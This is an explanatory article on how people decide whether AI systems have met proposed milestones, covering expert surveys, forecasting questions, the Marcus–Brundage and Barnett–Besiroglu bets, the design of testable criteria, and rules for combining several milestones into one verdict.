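# Judging whether AI systems have met proposed milestones, by crowd vote and by formal evaluation

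## Milestone challenges and the ways of deciding they are met

A milestone challenge is a task or test proposed as a mark of progress in artificial intelligence. Examples include beating a champion at Go, folding laundry as fast as a shop assistant, proving a publishable theorem, and passing for a human in conversation (the Turing test). A milestone's criteria are the written conditions under which it counts as met. People who disagree about whether a machine has met a milestone often disagree about the criteria or about who gets to apply them.

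People write these challenges for different reasons. Some want to direct research, like the organisers of the Angry Birds competition at the AI conference IJCAI, whose entrants must play unfamiliar levels of a video game about knocking down block towers with a catapult. Forecasters want concrete events to put dates on, because "human-level AI" is hard to think about directly. Two people who disagree about where the field is going can name a task and wait to see whether AI can do it. Other milestones serve as warnings. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one researcher at a leading laboratory chose the point at which AI systems can complete 40-hour tasks. Another milestone from the interviews is a system that proposes a new method of post-training (the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text)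 and shows that it works on a large model. Either would suggest that AI had begun to contribute to the research that produces its successors.

### The forms a challenge takes

The simplest milestone challenge is a single test. In March 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a project that studies the prospects of advanced AI, asked her readers for tasks that AI could not yet do in *Concrete AI tasks bleg* (Grace, 2016). She said that beating a top Go player in a five-game match would have been a good example "until recently". DeepMind's program AlphaGo had won such a match that month.

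Grace was collecting tasks for a survey list, which asks many respondents when they expect each of many milestones to be met. She wanted tasks from across the subfields of AI, some nearly achievable and some remote. They also had to be close enough to existing projects for respondents to picture them. For example, she preferred a robot winning a 5 km race to a robot winning an interpretive dance-off, which would need a broader mixture of skills. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* (2016) gives the full wording of the 32 resulting tasks, which range from writing simple Python code to writing a New York Times bestseller. The survey asked when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to.

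Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues reused many of the list's tasks in a 2019 survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), they report that the even-odds date for the bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034 in about three years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe a version with 39 tasks, including fine-tuning a language model and replicating a machine-learning paper. The rounds are comparable because the wording has barely changed. Grace, in *FAQ*, mentions only new questions and minor edits to keep the task descriptions accurate.

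Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Levermore (2023), who graded the list for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, gives the example of a top-forty song. Respondents gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have an even chance of writing one, but 27.5 per cent when asked for the chance within ten years. The gap is far larger for the broadest milestones. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives even-odds dates from the fourth AI Impacts round, which researchers answered in December 2024. The date was 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2098 for machines being able to automate every occupation. These dates are 56 years apart, although the two milestones look nearly equivalent. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in earlier rounds and do not know what accounts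 for it.

A forecasting question specifies one event and how to decide whether it has happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a 2026 question about when an AI model will succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The answer will be decided by a benchmark run by METR, an organisation that measures the length of task that AI systems can complete. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (forecasters with unusually good records) and 2037 among the public. Such questions are more useful over short horizons, because people can score the forecasts while they still matter. For this reason, AI Digest asked people in its 2025 survey to forecast a single year of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses the results.

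A bet adds a stake and an opponent who has reason to read the wording closely, as in the wager between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage. When a prize is offered, an administrator applies its own rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute, for example, offers a million dollars for each of its Millennium Prize Problems, and the AI Impacts list now has an entry named after them.

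### Who decides

None of these forms comes with a judge built in, and the candidates differ in what they cost and what they overlook.

The easiest way to decide whether a milestone has been met is to accept the developer's own claim. The developer knows the system best and has seen the failed attempts, but it also chooses which attempts to publish and has a product to sell. Public claims can also understate progress. Levermore points out that laboratories may have met more milestones than they disclosed, so a count based on announcements is probably low.

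The proposer knows what the challenge was for, and asking them takes little more than their time. But their standard may be partly unstated, and they may have an interest in the verdict. When Brundage graded his own forecasts for 2017, he tried to be explicit about how he judged each one true or false, but still did not expect to remove all the ambiguity.

A panel reduces the influence of any one person's stake in the result, but someone has to recruit the members and give them time to study the evidence. Panels do best on narrow questions. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay on the AI Impacts forecasts, Alexander mentions three judges who all agreed that the poker program Pluribus had met the poker task when it beat professionals in 2019. Experts disagree more on looser questions, even when they are given the same definition. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers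 on artificial general intelligence, defined as a system able to do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3 per cent (23 people) said such a system already exists, and another 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. A majority vote on whether it already exists would have produced a clear "no" and hidden this disagreement.

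Once a voting website is built, each crowd verdict costs little. On Chatbot Arena, for instance, visitors see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. A crowd can cover far more questions than a panel, including some that no panel would have thought to ask. But the voters are self-selected, and they may vote for answers they cannot check.

A formal test takes a lot of work to prepare, because someone must write the tasks, check the answers and often pay people to attempt the tasks for comparison. After that, anyone who applies the test reaches the same verdict. However, it measures only what its tasks cover. It also becomes less reliable once questions or answers leak into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, because a high score may then reflect memorization.

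Mathematical proofs can be checked more strictly, with a proof assistant such as Lean, which verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. The work lies in translating the statement and the proof into that language, and the software cannot check whether the translated statement matches the intended one. The AI Impacts task on theorems calls for a system that can "routinely and autonomously" prove theorems publishable in top journals, and come up with the theorems as well. A proof assistant can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the system meets the conditions "routinely", "autonomously" and "publishable", which make up most of the task.

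A formal evaluation is a test with fixed tasks, fixed conditions and a scoring rule set before the system is run. A community-voted benchmark is a ranking or verdict based on the votes of whoever chooses to take part. The two differ in who writes the tasks, who judges the answers, and whether the rule for judging was fixed beforehand, and these can vary independently. In the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, people do the grading, but the problems and marking rules are set before the contest starts. On a voting site, visitors write the questions and judge the answers. The formula that turns their votes into ratings can be as fixed as an exam's, but nobody has fixed the standard that each voter applies. The AI Impacts list has tasks written in advance but no appointed judge. An objection to "crowd voting" might therefore be an objection to the questions, the voters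 or the lack of a fixed standard, and the remedy depends on which it is.

### When the task stands in for something else

Even a competent judge with a fixed rule can correctly decide that a milestone has been met when the task is a poor test of the ability people care about. Most milestones are proxy tasks, which are easy to check and stand in for a broader ability that is hard to check. Chess is the standard example. In the early days of computing, people wanted to know whether a machine could think, and chess seemed to require thinking and had a clear winner. IBM's Deep Blue fully met the milestone in 1997 when it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but it did so by searching through enormous numbers of positions and scoring them, and it could do nothing except play chess.

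Similarly, OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. A person who passes has usually learned to follow a long argument, keep track of a case and notice when they do not know something. GPT-4 had been trained on a vast amount of text but was unreliable at all three. The exam also gives candidates the facts they need, whereas a practising lawyer has to find them.

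In both cases, inferring ability from a test result assumes that whatever gets a candidate through the test also produces the wider ability. Long experience supports this assumption for human candidates. That experience does not apply to a machine that reaches the same score by another route, so someone has to establish the assumption again for the machine. Current tests also have this problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that benchmark software tasks lack the messy features of real work, such as incomplete information and coordination among several agents, and may therefore overstate progress. It also notes that experts disagree over whether gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming.

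Driverless cars took much longer than many people predicted, which fits a pattern of AI mastering artificial tasks early and real-world tasks late. The AI Impacts list fits that pattern less well. Levermore judged that, relative to the experts' forecasts, AI had moved faster in text generation and coding but slower in robotics and game playing, and games are about as artificial as tasks get. Experts in 2022 expected AI to master Angry Birds before any other task on the list, but it had not done so when Alexander wrote. The game may be hard for machines in a way nobody foresaw, or perhaps no well-funded laboratory cared enough to try, in which case the task may have been "feasible" in the survey's sense all along. So an unmet milestone is weak evidence of inability unless someone has made a serious attempt.

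### Which of the AI Impacts tasks count as met

AI Impacts leaves it to others to judge which tasks on its list have been met. Grace and colleagues kept every 2016 task in the later surveys, including any they would have judged already achieved. Levermore counted 10 of the 32 tasks as met by February 2023. Alexander counted 11 when he compared the list with the 2016 forecasts, and 9 when he compared it with the 2022 forecasts. The table lists every task that Levermore or Alexander marked as met, with the year where Alexander gives one.

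| Task, shortened from the AI Impacts wording | Levermore | Alexander, against 2016 forecasts | Alexander, against 2022 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group images of unfamiliar objects into classes | Met | 2021 | 2021 |
| Learn to sort lists much longer than any in training | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Write clear Python code for simple algorithms | Met | 2021 | 2021 |
| Answer easily searched factoid questions better than an expert | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
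| Answer easily searched open-ended questions better than an expert | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Give good answers where no definite answer exists | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Explain a machine's game moves to a layman | Met | 2022 | 2022 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Met | 2019 | 2019 |
| Turn a short video of a scene into one from a new angle | Met | 2021 | Not met |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | Met | 2022 | Not met |
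| Write a school history essay that earns high grades and passes plagiarism detectors | Not met | 2023 | 2023 |

Eight tasks are judged met in every count, which is about as close to general agreement as the list allows. That agreement rests on the judgments of Levermore, Alexander and the three judges Alexander mentions. Levermore calls his verdicts "a little subjective" and gives a 90 per cent interval of 7 to 15 tasks, so by his own estimate the share met could be anywhere from about a fifth to nearly half. He also needed an observable test for "feasible", and chose whether a laboratory had publicly done the task.

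Shortening a task's description can also change the standard for meeting it. Alexander's version of the laundry task requires the robot to match "the best humans", while the original requires only the quality and speed of the median clothing-store employee. A judge using the short version would expect a much better robot before deciding the milestone had been met.

The verdicts also determine how accurate the forecasters appear. Levermore estimated that the 2016 experts had expected about 9 tasks to be met by then, against his count of 10. He gave them a Brier score of 0.21, a measure of squared error on which zero is perfect and answering 50 per cent every time earns 0.25. The 2022 respondents did far worse. They predicted that the poker task would be met in 2027, eight years after Pluribus, and simple Python code in 2025. Alexander considers the excuse that they were confused to find tasks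 on the survey that had already been met. He replies that they also predicted between four and ten years for five tasks that, according to the judges, ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. That is a fair reply, but it relies on the same judges. If the judges were lenient about what counts as a good answer or a clear explanation, the experts were less wrong than they appear, and some of them may have read the tasks more strictly.

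All of these counts date from the first half of the 2020s. Levermore declined to revise his tally for GPT-4 because doing so would have broken his own criteria, as he explains in a note above the summary in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of his post. The verdicts on the 22 remaining tasks therefore describe the systems of February 2023. Such verdicts can quickly become outdated. Grace and colleagues note that the AI Index, an annual review of the field, reported in April 2024 that AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

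## Writing criteria that a system can fail

Criteria settle an argument only if some possible result would count as failure. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the State of AI Report 2026. The last of its nine predictions for the next twelve months is "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the prediction does not define AGI (artificial general intelligence). Benaich grades his own predictions every year, so he will have to choose a definition after seeing the systems he applies it to. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI before asking its expert panel about it. Lee reports that its definition requires a system to outdo a professional in the top tenth at no more than five times a person's cost, so a system can fail on performance or on cost.

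Loose wording also lets honest people reach different verdicts on the same facts. In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of the code within three to six months. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, marked this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. Someone who counts lines might have marked it true, at least for some companies.

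### What the criteria have to fix

The criteria should specify the harness as well as the model. A harness is the software that controls a model's tools, its memory and the number of attempts it gets during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for one OpenAI model on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it keep notes, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that also preserved its earlier reasoning. If the milestone had been "90 per cent on ARC-AGI-3", people could have disagreed about whether the model had met it. The criteria should also say whether an unreleased model counts, since outsiders cannot test one.

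Criteria also need to limit how specialised the system may be, or a single-purpose program like Deep Blue could pass. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual, well-known tasks is not enough to show general intelligence. But a ban on all preparation would be too strict, since people also train for the work they do.

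Criteria can also guard against contamination. Mantic's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gives the terms of an older bet by the forecasters Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu. One of the bet's milestones, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, counts only if the questions were clearly not in the training set. Outsiders can rarely inspect training data, so a simpler rule is to use questions written after training ended.

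Human help is easy to overlook, especially in rules written before AI was capable. In December 2026 the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its prize for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that a mathematician produced with Anthropic's model Claude. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute wrote its rules before AI was a consideration. Everyday tasks raise the same difficulty. The economist Basil Halperin asked a model to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, and told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that it did the job but he had to babysit it for three hours. Whether the model "can move playlists" depends on how much human help the criteria allow.

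Without a cost limit, a developer can meet a milestone with a demonstration too expensive for anyone to repeat. Besiroglu set one in a bet with the mathematician Daniel Litt about whether AI could write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. The AI may cost at most $100,000 a paper to run. But more expensive runs are not always better. The near-perfect ARC-AGI-3 run cost $19,000, and the weaker one cost $26,000.

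A criterion should state both the number of attempts allowed and the required reliability. A system that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in three hundred. If the developer publishes only the success, readers can't distinguish the system from one that never fails. Barnett and Besiroglu guarded against this on a programming test by counting only the system's first answer to each problem. For driverless cars, they required fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

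A claim also needs evidence that matches its definition. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, defined AGI in March 2026 as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, but Roytburg notes that Huang did not mention that test when he declared AGI had arrived in September. For most milestones, the evidence should include failed attempts and enough detail for someone else to repeat the test. A deadline also needs a precise meaning, because "by the end of 2027" could mean that a system has done the task by then, that someone has published the result, or only that the task has become possible.

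Finally, someone has to decide whether the criteria have been met. One bet that Taylor lists has almost no criteria except a judge and a date. If Litt says on 31 December 2030 that AI has generated interesting mathematical research, one party pays $1,000, and if he says it has not, the other pays. This will produce a clear verdict, but anyone forecasting it has to forecast Litt's opinion. A bet can also end without a judge if one side concedes. By August 2026 Litt had conceded a bet on whether AI could write a paper worthy of a prestigious journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*. "Worthy" is also vague, but Litt, a mathematician who had a reason to dispute it, was willing to admit that he had lost.

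### The bet between Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, a bet that Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage published on 30 December 2024, is the most widely discussed attempt to write such criteria for general intelligence. Brundage wins if AI can perform at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, and Marcus then gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has promised to donate his amount whatever happens, so the winner in effect decides where all $22,000 goes. At these odds, Brundage comes out ahead on average only if his chance of winning is above 20,000/22,000, or about 91 per cent.

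The tasks come from lists that Marcus published in 2023 and 2024. The two men left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so that the bet would not depend on progress in robotics.

| What criteria must fix | What the bet lays down | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which system | AI systems, but not ten completely separate ones | Whether unreleased systems count |
| Specialisation | Some tailoring to each task, at reasonable cost | How much tailoring is too much |
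| Training exposure | Films and novels must be new to the system, and it may not read reviews | Exposure on the other tasks |
| Human help | "Little or no" involvement in books, screenplays and discoveries | Whether choosing the best of many drafts counts as involvement |
| Cost | About $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks a task | Whether this pays for preparing the system once or for each piece of work |
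| Attempts | No limit | Whether failed attempts count against the system |
| Reliability | 20 successes on 20 papers in the mathematics task | A figure for the other nine tasks |
| Evidence | The task must be technically feasible, even if nobody has done it | How to show feasibility without a demonstration |
| Deadline | End of 2027 | How long the judges may take afterwards |
| Judge | A panel that both men agree on, with broad discretion | Who sits on it |

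Marcus and Brundage do not want a task to count as failed merely because it has no commercial value, so the rule on feasibility avoids the problem with Angry Birds. The panel may therefore have to rule on a task nobody has tried. It could run its own test, but the computing for a single task at the full allowance would cost about 45 times the money at stake. The panel will probably have to rely on work that companies and researchers have done for other reasons.

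There are good reasons to give the panel wide discretion. One commenter on Marcus and Brundage's post observed that companies competing to pass a test will look for ways to game it, and judges with discretion can reject a success that follows the wording but misses the point. They can also accept sensible answers that an answer key would mark wrong. When another reader asked what an AI should say about films whose meaning viewers dispute, one of the bettors replied that he would accept an answer setting out the considerations on each side. But discretion is a poor substitute for decisions the bettors could have made in advance, such as fixing the number of attempts, which would not have made the tasks any easier to game.

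### Which of the ten tasks anyone can check

The bettors say that ordinary adults can do four of the tasks, that two require experts, and that four are at the limit of what the most proficient people can do. The table keeps these groups in their original order but sorts the tasks by how easy they are to check.

| Task | Human level | What a check can settle | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
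| Convert published proofs into a form that software can verify | Most proficient | Whether every step is valid | Whether the formal statement means the same as the original |
| Write legal briefs without inventing cases | Expert | Whether each cited case exists | Whether the brief is cogent and persuasive |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions | Ordinary adult | Whether sources support each claim | Whether the writing is engaging |
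| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Expert | Whether the program passes its tests | Whether bugs remain, and how hard the program should be |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Ordinary adult | Levels completed and time taken | Which games to use, and what counts as mastering the basics |
| Read a new novel and answer questions about it | Ordinary adult | Answers about the plot | Answers about motives and implications |
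| Watch a new film, follow it and know when to laugh | Ordinary adult | Whether the summary invents events | Whether it laughs at the right moments |
| Make a paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber discovery | Most proficient | Whether the result holds up | How important it is |
| Write an Oscar-caliber screenplay | Most proficient | Almost nothing | Its quality |
| Write Pulitzer-caliber books, both fiction and non-fiction | Most proficient | Almost nothing | Their quality |

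The difficulty of a task has little to do with how hard the result is to check. Converting proofs is among the most demanding tasks for people, yet software can do most of the checking. The last three tasks in the table are a serious problem for the bet. Brundage needs eight tasks and there are only seven others, so he cannot win unless the panel accepts at least one discovery, screenplay or pair of books as prize-winning quality. Discoveries may be especially difficult to judge by the deadline, since it can take many years to learn whether a result has changed a field.

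A reader suggested making the writing tasks more testable by having judges read a mixture of award-winning work and AI work, all of it unfamiliar to them. The AI would pass if they grouped its text with the winners and fail otherwise. The organisers would still have to decide how many texts each system may submit, and to find qualified judges who have not read the recent prizewinners.

Even the easier tasks are underspecified. One commenter objected that an AI might by luck write one legal brief without invented cases, and that the bet does not say how often it must do so. Another pointed out that 10,000 lines of an operating system are much harder to write than 10,000 lines of an ordinary website, and that a line of code does far more in some programming languages than in others. That commenter could not think of a way to specify the difficulty without specifying the program too closely.

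Several people have also objected that the bar is too high for AGI. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the analyst firm Forrester, describes several of the tasks as closer to superintelligence, meaning ability well beyond that of people. This is a fair objection to using the list as a set of requirements, since very few people could write an Oscar-caliber screenplay and nobody concludes that the rest lack general intelligence. But Marcus and Brundage claim only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, which does not imply that a system with seven lacks it.

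Summaries of the bet tend to lose the distinction between tasks for ordinary adults and tasks at the limit of human ability. Roytburg presents the screenplay as something a well-educated adult can write, though the bettors place it at the limit of human ability. In the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem doubts that most people would find even the tasks for ordinary adults as easy as Marcus expects. The panel could check this by giving the same films, novels and games to a sample of adults, and could use their results as the standard.

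### Two amendments, and what 20 out of 20 proves

Marcus and Brundage have changed two tasks since publishing the bet. They originally asked for "engaging brief biographies and obituaries", and later added that both should match the length and quality of New York Times obituaries. The judges can now compare entries with thousands of published examples, but they still have to decide what counts as equal quality.

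The change to the mathematics task was larger. The original wording called for a system that could convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form suitable for verification. Daniel Litt raised concerns about it with Ernest Davis, who had framed the task. The amended rule addresses the practical difficulty that a published proof usually relies on earlier theorems, which may be missing from a proof assistant's library. The assistant accepts a step only if it can trace the step back to results in that library, so when theorems are missing, a system would have to formalise the earlier papers too, and perhaps the papers those rely on.

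Under the amended rule, the proofs may use only theorems and definitions from existing formal libraries, or ones that a reader can trace back to such libraries within N additional pages. The system must succeed on 20 out of 20 such papers from different areas of mathematics. The bettors called this a softening, and the choice of papers is easier. But the limit is still imprecise, because the published value of N is "TBA". An N of zero would require the papers to be nearly self-contained, while an N of several hundred could require the system to formalise a textbook first.

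A system that passes by converting all 20 papers correctly could still fail on about one paper in seven overall. Suppose it converts each paper correctly with probability p, independently of the others. Its chance of converting all 20 is then p²⁰, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 0.861. A system with a lower success rate would pass less than one time in twenty, so a pass shows, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate of at least about 86 per cent.

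| True success rate on a paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 | Chance of at least 19 out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 7% |
| 86% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 12% | 39% |
| 95% | 36% | 74% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |

The test would also often fail good systems. A system that converts 95 per cent of papers correctly would fail almost two times in three, and a system needs a success rate of about 96.6 per cent to have an even chance of passing. Allowing one failure would let through many more good systems, but also more poor ones. The only way to reduce both kinds of error is to use more papers. Showing a success rate of at least 95 per cent with the same confidence takes 59 successes in a row, and showing at least 99 per cent takes 299.

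The calculation assumes one attempt at the test, on papers drawn at random from those that qualify. If ten laboratories each enter a system with an 86 per cent success rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40 per cent. The chance is roughly the same if one laboratory takes the test ten times with new papers. If a developer can choose the papers, the result is weak evidence of how the system would perform on others. The rule requires different areas of mathematics but does not specify who chooses the papers or whether a system may try again.

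Even so, the mathematics task is much better specified than the rest. By the same calculation, one flawless legal brief shows only that the system succeeds at least 5 per cent of the time. A panel that accepted a single brief would be settling for much weaker evidence than it requires for proofs. It could avoid this by fixing the number of briefs before reading any. Similarly, a car would have to drive about 300,000 miles without a major mistake to show with 95 per cent confidence that it makes fewer than one per 100,000 miles.

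### Where the bet stands in late 2026

Marcus has been ahead so far. In 2025 he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. Taylor judged the prediction correct but said AI could perhaps pass the reading task.

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Marcus posted a first reaction that he called very tentative. gleem quotes him as hoping to see whether Astra could make progress on the ten tasks and saying that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded on any of them. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology publication, reports that he estimated in a 6 September article that Astra might meet one or two of the ten. This is compatible with his first reaction, because the estimate concerned what Astra might be capable of and the earlier statement concerned what AI had already achieved. Both counts leave Brundage at least six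 tasks short, with less than 16 months to go. However, Marcus is one of the two bettors, and a more lenient reader of the criteria could count more.

Brundage's position at the time of the bet implied great confidence, and in 2025 he still expected, "very roughly", something clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. Other forecasters were much more doubtful. On 6 January 2025, a week after the bet began, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* collectively gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance of winning. The same page showed a 99 per cent chance that before 2030 AI could read a novel and reliably answer questions about it, and a 90 per cent chance that it could convert arbitrary proofs by then. These figures are too old to serve as a current forecast, but they show that people could expect AI to manage individual tasks within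 a few years and still doubt that it would manage eight by the deadline.

In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis proof created a difficult case under the discovery task for the panel to judge once it exists. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof amazing but said it had required extensive guidance from Alpöge, the mathematician, over months. He also said that, as far as he had heard, no new techniques or concepts had yet come out of it. He does not mention the bet, but on his account the proof would fail the condition of "little or no human involvement" and might not be paradigm-shifting either. A judge who thought Claude had done most of the work could disagree about the first point, since the bet does not define "little".

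The proof is impressive, but it does not meet the criteria of the mathematics task either. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Alpöge released it directly in Lean, at 17 million lines, and a group of independent mathematicians checked it with several programs. To meet the bet's criteria, a system must formalize 20 existing papers written in ordinary mathematical language. A system that can produce such a long formal proof may well be able to do that, and a test on 20 papers would be fairly easy to arrange once someone sets N and chooses the papers.

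As of 27 June 2026, the published terms still did not name any judges. Until Marcus and Brundage agree on a panel, nobody can make a binding decision on any of the ten tasks.

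## Combining several milestones into one verdict

Lists of milestones usually come with one of three rules for combining the separate rulings into one verdict. A system may have to meet every criterion, or a set number of them (eight of the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet), or it may earn points on each part that add up to a weighted score.

The same test results can lead to different verdicts depending on the rule used to combine them. Suppose a system gets full marks on five tests and zero on a sixth. It fails if it must pass all six, but succeeds if five are enough. It also succeeds if the pass mark is an average of 80 per cent, because it averages 83 per cent despite the zero.

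### When a system must meet every criterion

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks forecasters when someone will announce a single system that meets four criteria, which Transpolitica's *Measuring AGI* lists in full. In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, posted that AI had reportedly met three of them. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), a brief summary of his post, he credited each to a different model.

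| Part | What the system must do | Model credited | What has become of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | GPT-4.5 | The Loebner contest last took place in 2019 |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust version, such as the Winogrande data set | GPT-3 | The original contest ran once, in 2016; the data sets are public |
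| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile on the full section of an exam from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | GPT-4 | A digital exam has replaced the paper one |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | None | The game is unchanged |

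The Loebner contest offered its silver prize for a chat program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation. A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that readers can resolve only by using common knowledge. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, the reader has to work out whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase.

The three credits are less secure than the summary suggests. OpenAI's own figure for GPT-3 on Winogrande was below 80 per cent, so if any model has met that criterion, it was a later one. The credit for GPT-4's SAT result is uncertain because OpenAI has not published how many SAT exams were in its training data. The difficulty of the Turing test depends on who the judges are. Because judges in past Loebner contests had put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, Metaculus's administrators read the criterion as an adversarial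 test with reasonably well-informed judges. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes it the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people are trying to make the system fail.

Even if all three credits hold, they belong to three different models. The question's text, which the designer Andy Matuschak copied into his public notes, requires a single "unified" system, integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress while it plays Montezuma's Revenge. This requirement is meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs, but it still allows a single specialised model, according to *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would*, an online comment on the question. A developer could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge, and the same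 network would handle all of them without being any more general.

The remaining part is the game. Specialised programs had explored all 24 rooms by 2018, but only after thousands of hours of play. It is unclear whether today's general models would fail under the question's conditions or whether nobody has seriously tried. *Diario TI's ¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* describes a review by the AGI Society that makes this distinction by listing measured abilities separately from those for which it found no comparable tests of Astra. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the distinction does not affect the verdict, because either an untested part or a failed one is enough to prevent a positive verdict.

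The forecasts fit this reading. In June 2022, when 497 people had answered, the Metaculus community's date was October 2028. It later moved as early as 18 October 2025, the date quoted in *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a question on the play-money betting site Manifold. In March 2025 traders there put the chance at 29 per cent, and one cited Montezuma's Revenge and the "unified" rule as reasons for betting against it. By August 2025 the Metaculus median had moved later, to April 2027, and in late July 2026 it was 23 August 2028, close to the 2022 forecast.

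The forecasters probably doubt that anyone will soon demonstrate all four abilities in one system in a form that Metaculus accepts. AI improved enormously over those four years, so they can hardly have concluded that it was getting further from the abilities themselves. The moderators had not resolved the question by that July. To do so, they would have to decide which present-day tests can replace a contest that no longer exists, and how to treat a limit on training data that nobody outside the developer can check.

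### When a set number is enough

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered a bet that they would lose if just two of seven events happened by 1 January 2026. Their post, *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, responded to one that put the chance that AI was three to seven years from extremely dangerous capabilities at more than 30 per cent. They offered the bet at even odds, along with a version running to 2030 at three to one in their favour. One person took each version, with Barnett and Besiroglu staking $500 against $500 on the first and $500 against $1,500 on the second.

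Their opponents therefore needed any two of the seven events to occur. The table lists the events, Barnett's assessment of each after a closer look, and the position at the first deadline.

| Event | Barnett's later assessment | By 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | Guessing earns 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years | Averages were well above 80%, but the criterion applies to each subject |
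| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion at cloud prices | The existing trend would have been enough | Depends on cost estimates |
| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine | Developers had reported this |
| Over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming test, counting first answers only | Incorrect programs could pass the tests | No clear result, as developers had moved to other tests |
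| Olympiad gold in mathematics | Possibly easier than he had been told | Two developers' systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025 |
| A robot that loads and unloads a dishwasher reliably at near-human speed | He still expected to be right | No published error rates and timings of the kind required |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by a self-driving Tesla | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime | No published figures from Tesla of the kind required |

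The mathematics results were enough to decide the bet, so the other five events no longer mattered. A strict reader could still object to the MATH score, because the bet's terms exclude results from systems that had seen the test questions in training. In February 2025, according to Mantic, traders gave Barnett and Besiroglu only an 8 per cent chance of winning.

By then both had given up. Barnett wrote in November 2022 that he would probably lose, and he conceded in March 2023, nearly three years before the deadline. Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. Barnett thought two events would very probably happen, though he did not claim that they already had. He also thought that if he won, it would be on a technicality.

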